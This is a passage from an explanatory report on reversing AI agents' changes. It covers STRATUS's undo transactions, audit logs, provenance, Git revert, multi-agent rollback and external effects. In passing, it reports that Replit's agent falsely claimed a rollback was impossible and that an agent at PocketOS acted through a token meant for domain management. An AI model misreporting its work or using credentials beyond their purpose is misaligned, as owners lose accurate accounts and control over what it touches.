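where the weights *w* are positive and a complete crash counts as infinite. Each repair attempt then runs as a transaction:

1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. For each change, STRATUS puts the previous state of the affected resource on a stack.
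3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent works through the stack from the latest change to the earliest, and the repair agent can try a different plan.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a repair shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. The severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes the whole repair, which brings the severity back to 15. In another example, an upgrade first raises the severity from 15 to 22 but ends with it at 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade.

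Chen and colleagues prove that, between transactions, the severity never exceeds its level when the fault was first detected, a property they call Transactional No-Regression. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that each transaction has a limited number of commands, and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. They admit that the last assumption is hard to meet for data inside applications and for effects on outside services.

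The guarantee also does not cover two kinds of harm. Customers are using the shop while a transaction runs, so they experience the severity of 30 even if STRATUS later brings it back to 15. And if a repair damages data but triggers no alert, breaks no service guarantee and makes no machine unhealthy, the severity does not rise, so STRATUS does not undo the repair.

### Whether undo helped STRATUS repair more faults

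The researchers tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud faults, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Using GPT-4o, it repaired 9 of 13 faults in AIOpsLab (69.2%) and 9 of 18 in ITBench (50%), while the best competing agents repaired 46.2% and 9.2%. Its repeated attempts made it slower and more expensive, averaging about 14 minutes and $0.88 per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under 4 minutes and $0.21 for the best competitor.

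Switching off parts of STRATUS gave very different results on the two benchmarks:

| Version | AIOpsLab faults repaired | ITBench faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

In AIOpsLab, as in the AgentRewind experiments, a new attempt rarely succeeded when it started from the state a failed attempt had left. Undo made no difference in ITBench, because restarting the affected programs cleared the alerts in 8 of the 18 problems. The simulated faults did not return after a restart, whereas a real configuration error would. Because the AIOpsLab results cover only 13 problems, they suggest that undo helps but leave the size of the benefit uncertain.

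Several of the same researchers built *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a harder benchmark with 90 problems. It checks whether the agent has removed the fault itself, so a restart that only clears an alert does not count. It also adds "noise", or brief, unrelated disturbances such as a program that crashes and recovers. The table shows the share of faults repaired over three runs per problem.

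| Agent and model | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's narrow lead without noise, but they do not report results with undo switched off. With noise, STRATUS fell 15 points behind Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same model. Clark and colleagues observed that all the agents tended to pursue the first anomaly they found, which could be noise. STRATUS may also undo a good repair if a disturbance happens to raise the severity just afterwards. The large gap between the two models also suggests that undo cannot make up for a weak model.

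*POLAR* (2026) objects that people can check STRATUS's undo steps only after it has carried them out, and argues for working out how to undo an action before taking it. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that when several agents write to the same system, undoing one agent's work must not undo another's. STRATUS avoids this problem by allowing one writer at a time, but in a live shop, employees and other programs also make changes without waiting for STRATUS to finish.

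The published results for STRATUS come from simulated faults. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists four other repair-agent systems that their operators report using in production. Each report comes from the company that built the agent, and nobody has independently replicated any of them.

Odmark and colleagues use a more cautious version of the same idea in their test framework. It saves the affected Kubernetes resource before a change, watches the service for a short time and reverses the change automatically if the service gets worse. It stops after two reversals and waits for a person to review the third attempt, whereas STRATUS may retry a repair up to nine times. Their experiments did not measure how much the reversals helped.

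## How can one find out what an agent changed?

STRATUS can reverse a repair because it saves each resource's previous state before changing it. The shop's owner has no such record. She learns of the mistake from a customer's complaint and first has to work out what the agent changed. Any change she misses stays in place. She might, for example, restore the database rows without noticing that a folder is missing.

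A list of what an agent changed has to come from records that other software makes while the changes happen, because the agent's own account can be wrong or incomplete. The model writes that account from whatever is in its context, which the harness may have shortened. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. Even an accurate account covers only the commands the agent sent and the output it got back. If the agent runs `python cleanup.py` and the script prints "done", nothing in the context shows which files the script deleted.

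### What a useful log entry contains

Rajeev, the PwC consultant who recommended undo files, told IT Brew that a script can build an audit trail showing who or what ran it, on which object, when and what changed. To reverse a change, the owner also needs the earlier value and a handle, which points to whatever will restore it. Here is a possible entry for step 3 of the shop's task, in which the agent deleted the discount codes from the database:

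| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acted | Agent `shop-helper`, session 52, tool call 9 |
| Authority | Owner's request at 14:01, "retire the old discount codes"; database account `agent_write` |
| Tool and arguments | `run_sql`, with `DELETE FROM codes WHERE id BETWEEN 101 AND 140` |
| Based on | List of 40 codes created before this year, from tool call 4 |
| Object | Table `codes` in the live database, rows 101 to 140 |
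| Value before | 40 complete rows, saved in `undo/52-9.json`; the first is `SPRING10`, 10% off, valid until 31 December 2026 |
| Value after | No rows |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:07:03 |
| Handle | Insert the rows from `undo/52-9.json` |

The earlier value is the most useful field. It shows that the codes were valid until 31 December, so deleting them was a mistake, and it contains the data needed to restore them. The software has to save this value before the deletion or in the same transaction, as Guo and colleagues' proxy does.

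The "Based on" field shows that the mistake came from the agent taking "old" to mean created before this year, not expired. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, argues that every action should link back to the records that justified it. If one of those records turns out to be wrong, someone can then look up the actions that relied on it.

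The agent should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them. However, if nobody can alter the log, a customer's personal data cannot be erased from it on request, as Ding and colleagues point out. The entry above partly avoids this problem because the old rows are kept in a separate file, which the shop can delete after a fixed time.

### Where to keep the log

Three kinds of software can record an agent's actions, and each misses something.

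| Log kept by | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The instruction, the model's replies, and each tool call with its result | Changes a command made without reporting them; actions of programs the agent left running |
| Operating system | Which program read or wrote which file, and what it started or connected to | The instruction and the reason; changes inside remote services |
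| Service acted on | The requests it carried out, the account used and sometimes the old and new values | The reason; changes elsewhere; which agent acted, if several share an account |

In the shop's case, only the operating system's log would reliably list the files that a script deleted. The database's log would be the best record of the deleted rows, and the email provider's log would show which messages were sent. The framework's log connects these actions to the owner's request. Matching entries by time alone is unreliable on a busy system, so the harness should attach the same identifier, such as "session 52, call 9", to the command or request wherever the other software can record it.

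The account name in a service's log can be misleading. At PocketOS, the agent used a token that the company had created for managing web domains, so a log entry with only the token's name would not have shown that the agent made the change.

A service can also fail to log the requests it handles wrongly. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) gives the example of a misconfigured mail server that rejects valid messages. The server's log will almost certainly not contain those messages, because the server records messages only after processing them. Brown and Patterson therefore put a proxy in front of the server to record each request before the server interprets it.

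### Following a bad change to everything that depends on it

Provenance is a record of which actor made a change, from which inputs and on whose instruction. It forms a graph, in which an arrow from *x* to *y* means that somebody or something used *x* to produce *y*. The things that a bad item *b* may have affected are

*A*(*b*) = { *y* : a chain of arrows leads from *b* to *y*, with each step later than the one before }.

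In the shop, the bad item is the list of 40 codes from tool call 4. Following the arrows forward gives:

- the edited file of codes, and the release that contains it;
- the deleted database rows, the orders that customers then placed at full price, and the sales report that includes those orders;
- the 40 emails;
- a note in the agent's memory that these codes have expired.

The owner first has to follow the arrows backwards, from the complaint to the order at full price, then to the rejected code, the deletion and finally the wrong list. If she started from the deleted rows instead, she would find the orders and the sales report but miss the edited file and the emails.

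The graph can also include too much. The sales report depends on the orders, but its count of mugs sold may be the same with or without the discounts. Reversing everything in *A*(*b*) would therefore undo good work. Two older research systems, one for email servers and one for Linux machines, dealt with this problem in different ways.

### Rewind, repair and replay

Brown and Patterson wanted the people who run servers to be able to undo their own mistakes, which studies blamed for roughly 20% to 50% of outages. They had outlined the method a year earlier in *Rewind, Repair, Replay*. Their email version avoids tracing the effects of a mistake by going back to before it and repeating everything the users did afterwards:

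1. **Record.** During normal work, the proxy records each user's requests, and the storage system takes regular snapshots.
2. **Rewind.** After a mistake, the operator returns the server's entire disk to an earlier state.
3. **Repair.** The operator fixes the problem, for example by correcting a spam filter. The repair can be as drastic as replacing the mail software.
4. **Replay.** The proxy sends the recorded requests to the repaired server.

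For each request, the log records what the user wanted to do, not what the server did to its data. It also records whether the request succeeded and what the user was shown, usually as a hash, so that the system can compare the original result with the replay's. The proxy has 13 types of request, such as delivering, fetching or copying a message. Mail servers number messages by their position in a folder, so "delete message 7" could delete the wrong message after a repair. The proxy avoids this by giving every message a permanent identifier.

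Replay can contradict what users have already seen. If the corrected filter removes a message that somebody has read, the system puts an explanation in that person's mailbox. If the repair changes the contents of a message that a user read and then deleted, the reason for deleting it may no longer apply, so the system typically cancels the deletion and lets the user decide. Replaying the shop's orders would cause a similar conflict. The repaired database would accept the codes and calculate lower totals, but the customers would already have paid full price, so the shop would owe them refunds.

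Brown and Patterson tested the system with a simulated load of 10,000 users for 30 minutes:

- The proxy added between 62 milliseconds and about half a second to a typical email session.
- The log grew by an estimated 0.45 GB per day for every 1,000 users, after correcting for a bug that had doubled its size. A 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of requests for all 10,000.
- Rewinding took almost ten minutes. The storage system's own restore took eight seconds, but the operator could not have reversed it.
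- The system replayed 8.8 requests per second, 1.3 times the highest rate at which they had arrived.

At that speed, replaying a full day of peak traffic would take about 18 hours. Until the replay finished, new mail would wait, and users could read their mailboxes but not change them. The method therefore suits mistakes noticed within a few hours. Brown and Patterson measured only the software's performance, not whether operators would use it well.

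### Retro: repeating only what the mistake affected

Retro is a system for repairing a Linux computer after a break-in while keeping the work of its legitimate users. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, describe how it records programs' actions in a provenance graph and regularly takes snapshots of the files. In one of their examples, an intruder called Eve adds an account for herself to the computer's password file. An administrator later adds an account for Alice, who logs in and works. To remove Eve's change, Retro does the following:

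1. It returns the password file to a snapshot from before Eve's change and replaces her action in the graph with one that does nothing.
2. It repeats the later legitimate change to the file, so Alice's account comes back.
3. It looks at each later action that read the file and checks whether its input would now be different.
4. Alice's login used only her own entry, which is the same as before. Retro therefore leaves her session alone, along with everything she did in it.
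5. If an input is different, Retro repeats the action and then checks whatever used its output.

The check in step 3 keeps the repair small. When an intruder had changed the administrator's password, Retro had to repair 7 programs, functions and files, compared with 724 without the check. An earlier system, Taser, tracked possible contact with the attack without such a check, and could wrongly roll back hundreds or thousands of files. But when the researchers replaced the program that handles every login, the check did not make the repair smaller, because every later session depended on the altered program.

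Retro repaired the damage from all ten attacks in the tests, six of them without human help. In two others, the administrator had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two, someone had to redo the affected work by hand or decide to leave it.

Recording so much detail takes processing time and disk space. It added 35% to the processing time of a website for submitting research papers and produced 4 GB of logs a day, so a 2 TB disk could hold more than a year of logs. For workloads with constant activity, such as building the Linux kernel over and over, it added 89–127%, and the same disk would fill in about two weeks. A spare processor core removed almost all of the website's slowdown. Repairs were fast even with long logs. One took 0.3 seconds on a small log and 4.7 seconds on a log 10,000 times larger.

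Retro starts from the original bad action, which the administrator has to find before Retro deletes the relevant logs. It also relies on the intruder not tampering with its logs or with the kernel, the core of the operating system. Retro can repair only one machine. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, describes an early prototype that follows an intrusion's effects from one machine to another.

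For effects outside the machine, Kim and colleagues' system, Retro, uses compensating actions where possible. If a repair changes the text a user saw on screen, Retro emails the user the differences. If the repair changes what a program sent over the network, a person decides whether to ignore the difference, send the data again or deal with it by hand.

### What an unpredictable model changes

Both systems depend on repeating earlier actions, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Retro had a similar problem with remote logins. Each login creates new encryption keys, so Retro could not reproduce an old session, and the administrator had to redo it.

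Suppose the shop's agent wrote 20 product descriptions later that afternoon, and the owner approved them. Running the agent again after the repair would produce 20 new descriptions that nobody has checked. Keeping the recorded tool calls would be better wherever the agent's inputs would be the same after the repair. Retro's check can work here without calling the model, because it only compares inputs.

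The agent's context makes this comparison harder. The wrong list of codes stayed in the context after tool call 4 and could have influenced any later reply, so every later tool call in the session is in *A*(*b*), including those for the product descriptions. Retro can often narrow a dependency by repeating a single function in a program, but nobody can reliably tell which part of a context led to a particular reply. The owner can limit the problem by starting a new session for each unrelated task.

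When an input has changed, Brown and Patterson's way of handling deleted messages is a better guide than automatically repeating the original actions. The system would reverse any deletion that may have depended on the wrong information and let the owner decide whether the deletion still makes sense.

### Mistakes in the agent's memory

Many agents have a long-term memory, a store of notes that the harness can give the model in later sessions. If the shop's agent saved a note that the 40 codes had expired, it might read that note a week later, after the shop has been completely repaired, and tell a customer that a valid code no longer works.

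Deleting the note may not be enough, because the memory system may already have used it in a summary, a search index or a set of instructions for similar tasks. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark by Jung and colleagues that tests whether changing or removing one memory also updates the entries that depend on it. On two of its three tasks, the memory systems scored 3% and 1%.

Each note should therefore record where it came from, including the session and tool call that produced it. The owner could then find every note based on the wrong list and remove or correct it, while keeping later notes that are right. Restoring the whole memory to an earlier date would lose those later notes. If the agent saved false information from a malicious web page or email, the owner could also search for everything from that source.

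Summaries often lose the sources of the information they keep. A survey by Ding and colleagues describes a study by Kwon in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion without its source was worse than an empty memory, because the agent could no longer correct the conclusion. Saving the source first solved the problem. The survey also describes a system by Zhao and colleagues that withdraws everything derived from a deleted source and restores only the entries that pass a new check.

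Users may not know what their agent has remembered. An audit of 2,050 saved ChatGPT memories, also cited in the survey, found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's explicit permission. Ding and colleagues found in the published documentation of several commercial assistants that users can often view, delete or switch off memories, but that the assistants rarely show which memories came from others or offer a way to reverse an action that a memory influenced. Claude Code stores memory in files that users can edit, so the shop's owner could keep those files in Git and compare versions after a mistake.

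### Few research systems include rollback

Ding and colleagues published their survey in June 2026. They examined 435 works and recorded which operations on stored information each one covered. Retrieving information appeared in 269 works and writing it in 200, but keeping an account of how it was used appeared in only 88. Just 27 works, about 6%, had any rollback mechanism. The authors combined three kinds of rollback in that number:

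- **Internal-state rollback** reverses a change to what the agent has stored, such as the note about expired codes.
- **Workflow rollback** uses compensating actions to deal with a task that stopped partway, for example after the agent had deleted the rows but before it had deployed the new version.
- **External-effect rollback** tries to reverse something that has already taken effect elsewhere, such as a payment.

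Almost certainly fewer than 27 works describe a way to reverse an external effect. Ding and colleagues also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded, or what resources it required, after stored information was corrupted. Interest is growing, though, as 9.5% of the works from 2026 included rollback, compared with none of those from before 2025.

The paper describes its counts as estimates and its collection as a map of the field, not a complete census. The collection came from a search for research on information that agents keep between tasks, so the 6% is weak evidence of how many commercial agents have a rewind button.

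### Products that connect logs to snapshots

Rubrik, a security and AI operations company, released a "rewind" feature for agents in August 2025. According to IT Brew, it can reverse an agent's unwanted changes to files, databases, configurations and code repositories. Devvret Rishi, who runs Rubrik's AI business, said the feature takes snapshots of systems that the company's Agent Cloud product already monitors. If an agent's log is connected to snapshots, an administrator could in principle start from a bad action and find the snapshot from just before it.

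These are the vendor's claims, and IT Brew's article cites no independent test of them. A buyer would need to know whether the product takes a snapshot before every change or only on a schedule, and whether it can restore 40 rows without replacing the whole database, since other people may have changed the same tables later.

 Rishi himself warned that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

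A small firm can get some of the same protection by temporarily holding changes back from its main records. CJ Combs, a consultant at Columbus, described such a system to IT Brew. His client, a cleaning service, uses an agent to process job-completion forms, and the agent could overwrite a good record with a bad one. Combs added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary store and checks them for duplicates and signs of overwriting. If it finds any, an employee gets a notification and can undo the change.

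## How can one agent's changes be undone without losing everyone else's?

Even with a complete list of the agent's changes, the shop's owner can't always restore a snapshot taken before them, because that would also erase any changes employees and other agents have made since.

HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5*, a blog post by a backup vendor, describes an agent that wrongly downgrades a possible sale in a company's customer records. The sales forecast then changes automatically, and another system moves staff to other projects. By the time the sales team notices an hour later, a colleague has added notes from an important meeting to the same record. Restoring the old record could erase those notes, but correcting only the record could leave the forecast and the staffing plan wrong.

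### Going back, or cancelling one change

Git has a command for each approach. `git reset --hard` returns a branch to an earlier commit and drops all later commits from it. `git revert` is a compensating action that keeps every commit and adds a new one to cancel the changes in a single earlier commit. Developers usually prefer `git revert` on a shared branch because, after a reset, colleagues who have already copied the dropped commits may put them back by accident.

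Suppose three changes to the shop's delivery page each have their own commit:

1. At 10:00 the agent adds the sentence "Orders over $30 ship free." The correct limit is $50.
2. At 11:00 the bookkeeper corrects a phone number at the bottom of the page.
3. At 12:00 the warehouse manager changes the agent's sentence to "Orders over $30 ship free, except to Alaska."

Resetting the page to 9:59 would remove all three changes. To revert only the agent's commit, Git compares three versions of each passage: *B*, just before the agent's change; *A*, just after it; and *N*, the current version.

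- If *A* = *B*, the agent did not change the passage, and Git keeps *N*.
- If *N* = *A*, nobody has changed the passage since, and Git puts back *B*.
- If all three differ, Git reports a conflict and waits for somebody to resolve it.

At 11:30 the revert would remove the agent's sentence and keep the new phone number. After 12:00 it would cause a conflict, because the manager has edited the sentence. The owner could delete the sentence and lose the exception for Alaska, or keep it with the wrong limit. She wants "Orders over $50 ship free, except to Alaska", but that sentence is in none of the three versions, so she has to write it herself.

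Git would not have detected a conflict if the manager had written the exception as a separate paragraph further down. The revert would have succeeded, leaving an exception to an offer the page no longer mentioned. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) calls such a contradiction a semantic conflict, as distinct from textual conflicts, which Git detects, and build conflicts, in which the combined program no longer compiles. It is therefore worth running the tests and reading the result after a revert, even if Git reports no conflict.

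### Selective undo in shared editors

Software for editing a document together has the same problem whenever somebody presses undo. *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of undo:

- **Local undo** reverses the user's own latest change and skips over other people's.
- **Global undo** can reverse anybody's changes, but only in order, starting with the latest.
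- **Selective undo** can reverse any change, whoever made it and whenever they made it.

The owner needs selective undo. According to *Baseline* (2025), which describes a system for versioning data, the data should end up as if the unwanted operation had never happened but all later ones had. The system calculates an inverse operation and adds it as a new change, which it can send to everyone like any other edit. It doesn't delete the original operation from the history, because collaborators may already have copies that include it.

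The software has to adjust the inverse for later edits. If the agent inserts the five characters "free " at position 20, the inverse is to delete five characters from position 20. If somebody then adds 12 characters at the start of the line, the agent's word moves to position 32. The inverse must now start at position 32 too, or it will delete five characters of other text. Researchers call this adjustment operational transformation.

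*A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns* (2015) lists three formal conditions for a correct undo of this kind. One is that an operation followed directly by its inverse must leave the document unchanged. Another is that the undo must be the same whichever of two simultaneous edits the software applied first. All known "undo puzzles", in which undo gives a wrong or inconsistent result, come from adjustment rules that break this second condition or the third.

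An undo can meet its definition and still not do what the user wants. In Baseline, a later change to the same item overrides the inverse of an earlier one. If the delivery sentence is a single item, the manager's 12:00 rewrite overrides the undo of the agent's change, and the wrong limit stays on the page. The definition assumes that people would have made the same later edits without the agent's change, but the manager would not have mentioned a $30 limit if the agent hadn't done so first.

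Two people undoing the same change can also cause a surprise. *Scalable XML Collaborative Editing with Undo* (2010) gives each operation an effect counter:

1 − (number of undos) + (number of redos).

The operation has an effect only while the counter is above zero. If the agent deletes a paragraph and two employees undo the deletion at the same moment, the counter falls from 1 to −1 and the paragraph comes back. If the owner then decides the deletion was right and presses redo, the counter rises only to 0 and the paragraph stays, so she has to press redo again. Other systems avoid this by keeping the higher of two conflicting undo counts, so simultaneous undos count as one.

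### When another agent has used the result

Suppose one agent sets a shop's prices and another writes its advertisements. The pricing agent gives a mug the wrong price, and the advertising agent uses that price in ten advertisements. Undoing only the price change leaves the advertisements wrong. A cascading rollback also undoes the work that depends on the mistake, and any work that depends on that work.

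*Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming* (2026) sets out formal rules for undoing a chosen action in programs that exchange messages. The system also undoes the actions that depend on it, and leaves all others alone.

However, work that depends on a mistake may still be partly right. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a method that traces everything a faulty record may have affected, then keeps any step that has independent, trusted support. Of the remaining steps, it repeats only those that matter for the answer. The advertising agent would have to correct the price but could keep the statement that the mug is dishwasher-safe, because that came from the manufacturer.

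*MemTX* (2026) treats dependent items according to their type. It withdraws conclusions, and sets aside summaries and shared copies until it can rebuild them from sound sources. It compensates for tool calls where possible and lists the rest as leaked irreversible effects. MemTX cannot find a dependency that nobody recorded. Such methods are still at an early stage for several agents working together. A survey by Ding and colleagues found that research on transactions dealt almost entirely with single agents.

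A rollback can spread much further if each agent saves checkpoints at different times. Suppose the two agents have this morning:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Both agents start from saved states |
| 9:10 | The pricing agent sends the advertising agent a list of products |
| 9:20 | The advertising agent saves a checkpoint |
| 9:30 | The advertising agent tells the pricing agent which products it will promote |
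| 9:40 | The pricing agent saves a checkpoint |
| 9:50 | The pricing agent sends the new prices |
| 10:00 | The owner sees that the prices are wrong |

The pricing agent goes back to 9:40. The advertising agent has already used the wrong prices, so it has to go back to its 9:20 checkpoint, before it chose which products to promote. It may choose differently this time, but the pricing agent's 9:40 checkpoint contains the original choice, so the pricing agent has to go back to 9:00. The pricing agent may then send a different product list, so the advertising agent has to go back to 9:00 as well.

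Researchers who study rollback recovery call this the domino effect. Because of a mistake made after 9:40, both agents have lost an hour of work. If they had saved a joint checkpoint at 9:40, they would have lost only 20 minutes. Each agent could also prevent the domino effect here by saving a checkpoint just before it uses an incoming message. The advertising agent would then have to go back only to 9:50, and the pricing agent only to 9:40.

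### Cursor's undo with several agents

In late 2025, a Cursor 2.0 user with several agents open reported that undoing one agent's changes also undid the changes of all the others up to that point. A reply in the forum thread, *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, called this "a critical regression" in the new multi-agent feature and suggested trying version 2.0.40. The thread later closed automatically without anyone confirming a fix.

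Another user made a similar complaint in August 2026, in *Cursor needs a clearer revert workflow, especially when using Multitask*. According to the reply, agents running locally in parallel share one working folder, and each chat keeps snapshots of individual files. If agent A edits `checkout.js` and agent B then edits it too, reverting A's chat restores a version without B's edits. The reply called this a "known limitation" and gave no date for a fix.

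The two complaints may have different causes, because the steps in the 2025 report involve agents editing different documents, while the 2026 explanation is about edits to the same file. So version 2.0.40 may have fixed the original fault, even though users could still lose another agent's edits to a shared file in August 2026.

Cursor has also had the opposite problem. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a user of a test version from March 2026 reported that restoring a checkpoint reversed the main agent's changes but left its subagents' edits in place. The reply confirmed the problem and recommended `git reset`, which can also remove other people's uncommitted work.

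Other tools have similar limits. Kiro, a coding agent from AWS, also takes a snapshot of each file it edits, and according to its documentation, reverting a file loses any later manual edits to it. Unity, which makes game development software, has an assistant with checkpoints. Restoring one reverts all later changes to the project, including those the assistant did not make.

### A separate working copy for each agent

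In the August thread, Cursor advised committing often and using Git worktrees for parallel work. A worktree is an extra working folder with its own branch. It shares the repository's stored history with the other worktrees, so it uses less disk space and is faster to set up than a full copy.

Each agent works in its own worktree, and the owner reviews its branch before merging it into the main version. If she rejects the work, she deletes the branch and nobody else loses anything. After a merge, she can still revert the whole branch in one step, but she may run into the same conflicts as on the delivery page if others have since built on its changes. Merging the same branch again after a revert does not bring its changes back, because Git counts them as already merged. To restore them, she has to revert the revert.

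A user's unfinished work needs separate treatment. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that copies the user's uncommitted changes into the agent's worktree and commits them there as a baseline. When the task is finished, the assistant merges only the changes the agent made after that baseline.

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested whether agents work better in separate worktrees. In their system, a manager agent divides the task among several "engineer" agents. When a merge causes a conflict, the engineer whose commit caused it must resolve it. In the version without worktrees, all engineers shared one folder, and the manager told them to work on different files. The table shows average scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

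| Task | Single agent | Several agents, shared folder | Several agents, separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing research papers (PaperBench) | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Writing Python libraries (Commit0-Lite) | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

On PaperBench, agents sharing a folder did worse than a single agent. Geng and Neubig suggest this happened because PaperBench tasks have no predefined file structure, so the manager had to work out from the paper how to divide the work. Written instructions not to interfere with each other's work were less effective than separate folders. The experiment measured how well the agents completed their tasks, not how easily somebody could undo one agent's work.

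The system with worktrees cost about twice as much as a single agent on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite. It also took longer on both, partly because the manager merged and tested the engineers' work one piece at a time. On Commit0-Lite, four engineers did better than two, but eight did worse than four.

### How often separate branches conflict

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents' finished branches conflict. They took pairs of pull requests (proposals to merge a branch) that agents had open at the same time in public GitHub projects, one pair per project, and tried to merge the two in each pair. Of 601 pairs by the same coding agent, 19.8% had a textual conflict. Of 115 pairs by different agents, such as Cursor and Codex, 41.7% did. Differences between the projects may explain part of the gap, since those that use several coding agents may also be busier or larger.

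Four branches form six pairs, so at a rate of 19.8% per pair, they would have about a 73% chance of at least one conflict. The real chance is probably lower, since conflicts are likely to cluster in certain projects. But Xu and colleagues counted only textual conflicts. In 27% of them, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted, and in 15% both had created the same file with different contents.

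Dividing the work carefully reduces conflicts. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that larger pull requests are more likely to conflict, which suggests merging small pieces of work often. In interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 people who ran several coding agents said they split tasks so that the agents wouldn't touch each other's work. One who had misjudged the split spent more time reconciling the differences than doing the tasks one after another would have taken.

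*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes avoiding merges when agents are trying different solutions to the same problem. Each attempt gets its own copy-on-write branch of the file system. The system keeps the changes from the first branch to commit and invalidates the others. In early tests, creating a branch took less than 0.35 milliseconds. This method would not suit the shop's pricing and advertising agents, because the owner wants to keep the work of both.

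### AgentGit

Git worktrees separate files, but not agents' conversations or their progress through a task. *AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) adds commits, reverts and branches for this kind of state to LangGraph. A developer can start several branches from one checkpoint and run them in parallel.

The main saving comes from not repeating shared steps. If a task has *n* steps and step *i* has *xᵢ* options, running every combination from the beginning takes

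*n* · *x*₁ · *x*₂ · … · *xₙ* steps,

while branching from checkpoints takes

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + … + *x*₁*x*₂…*xₙ* steps.

In the experiment, agents collected summaries of research papers and then wrote an introduction, an analysis and a discussion. They had one way of collecting the summaries and two prompt styles for each of the three texts, which makes eight combinations. Running all eight takes 32 steps without checkpoints and 15 with them.

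Using GPT-4o-mini, AgentGit finished faster than plain LangGraph and two other frameworks, AutoGen and Agno. It used far fewer tokens than AutoGen and Agno but about as many as plain LangGraph. All four produced reports of similar quality. Li and colleagues tested only this one task, which didn't require undoing one agent's work while keeping another's. The results therefore support using AgentGit to compare alternatives efficiently, but they don't yet show that it can remove one agent's mistake from shared work.

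### What separate agents still share

A worktree separates only the code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that parallel agents still share network ports, databases and outside services unless somebody separates those too. If an agent runs a migration on a shared test database, deleting the agent's Git branch won't reverse the migration.

A repository's worktrees also share some Git data, including the list of stashed changes, so an agent that runs `git stash pop` may take another agent's work. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command in one worktree, that permission also usually applies in the repository's other worktrees, except on Windows.

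Giving each agent its own sandbox and database branch would remove most of this overlap, but it would take more computing resources and setup. The agents would also still share the shop's real stock of mugs, its payment account and its mailing list. Two agents can each test a sale of the last mug on their own copy of the database, but only one of those sales can go through in the live shop.

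## What remains after a rollback because it has left the system?

Once an agent's work reaches real customers, suppliers or banks, it has external effects, which are changes outside the recovery boundary. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo them. The owner can still cancel some and offset others, but some cannot be reversed at all.

### The output commit problem

Computer scientists met this problem long before language model agents existed. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes groups of programs that save checkpoints and return to them after a crash. Returning to a checkpoint cannot take back a character that a printer has printed or money that a cash machine has paid out. The system must therefore hold back each output until it can guarantee that it will never have to return to a state before that output.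 This is called the output commit problem, and the survey credits it to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini.

The patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* describes one solution. Each program logs incoming messages to disk, but it may start processing a message before it is logged. After a crash, the program returns to a checkpoint and processes the logged messages again. It always responds to the same messages in the same way, so it reaches the same state as before. A message that was not logged before the crash may be lost, along with everything that followed from it.

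The system therefore holds back an output until all the messages that led to it are in a log. Let *dᵢ* be the number of the latest message to program *i* on which the output depends, and let *ℓᵢ* be the number of the latest message that program *i* has logged. The system may release the output when

*ℓᵢ* ≥ *dᵢ* for every program *i*.

Suppose the shop's order program is about to print a packing slip. The slip depends on the third message to the order program and on the sixth message to the stock program, the one that reserved the goods. If the stock program has logged only five messages, the order program has to wait before printing. Otherwise a crash could erase the reservation, and the shop would have a slip for goods that were no longer reserved.

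### Why an agent cannot always wait

Logging solves the problem for crashes because a crash does not make the output wrong. The system only has to be able to return to the state from which it sent the output. After an agent's mistake, the owner wants to return to a state before the output, and may want to do so days or weeks later.

People often discover a mistake from the output itself. The shop's owner learned of hers from a customer's complaint, so holding the emails for an hour would probably have changed nothing. Most IT leaders in the Kore.ai survey said they took at least an hour to detect a malfunction, so a short delay would often end before anyone noticed the problem.

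Waiting also has drawbacks when nothing is wrong. Elnozahy and colleagues measure them by how late each output arrives and how much the system slows down. According to the patent, even a confirmation of receipt counts as output, and holding it back can cause delays and timeouts. Waiting is also a problem for an agent because it needs answers. To find out whether a supplier will accept an order for 200 mugs, it may have to place the order, and it cannot plan the delivery until the supplier replies.

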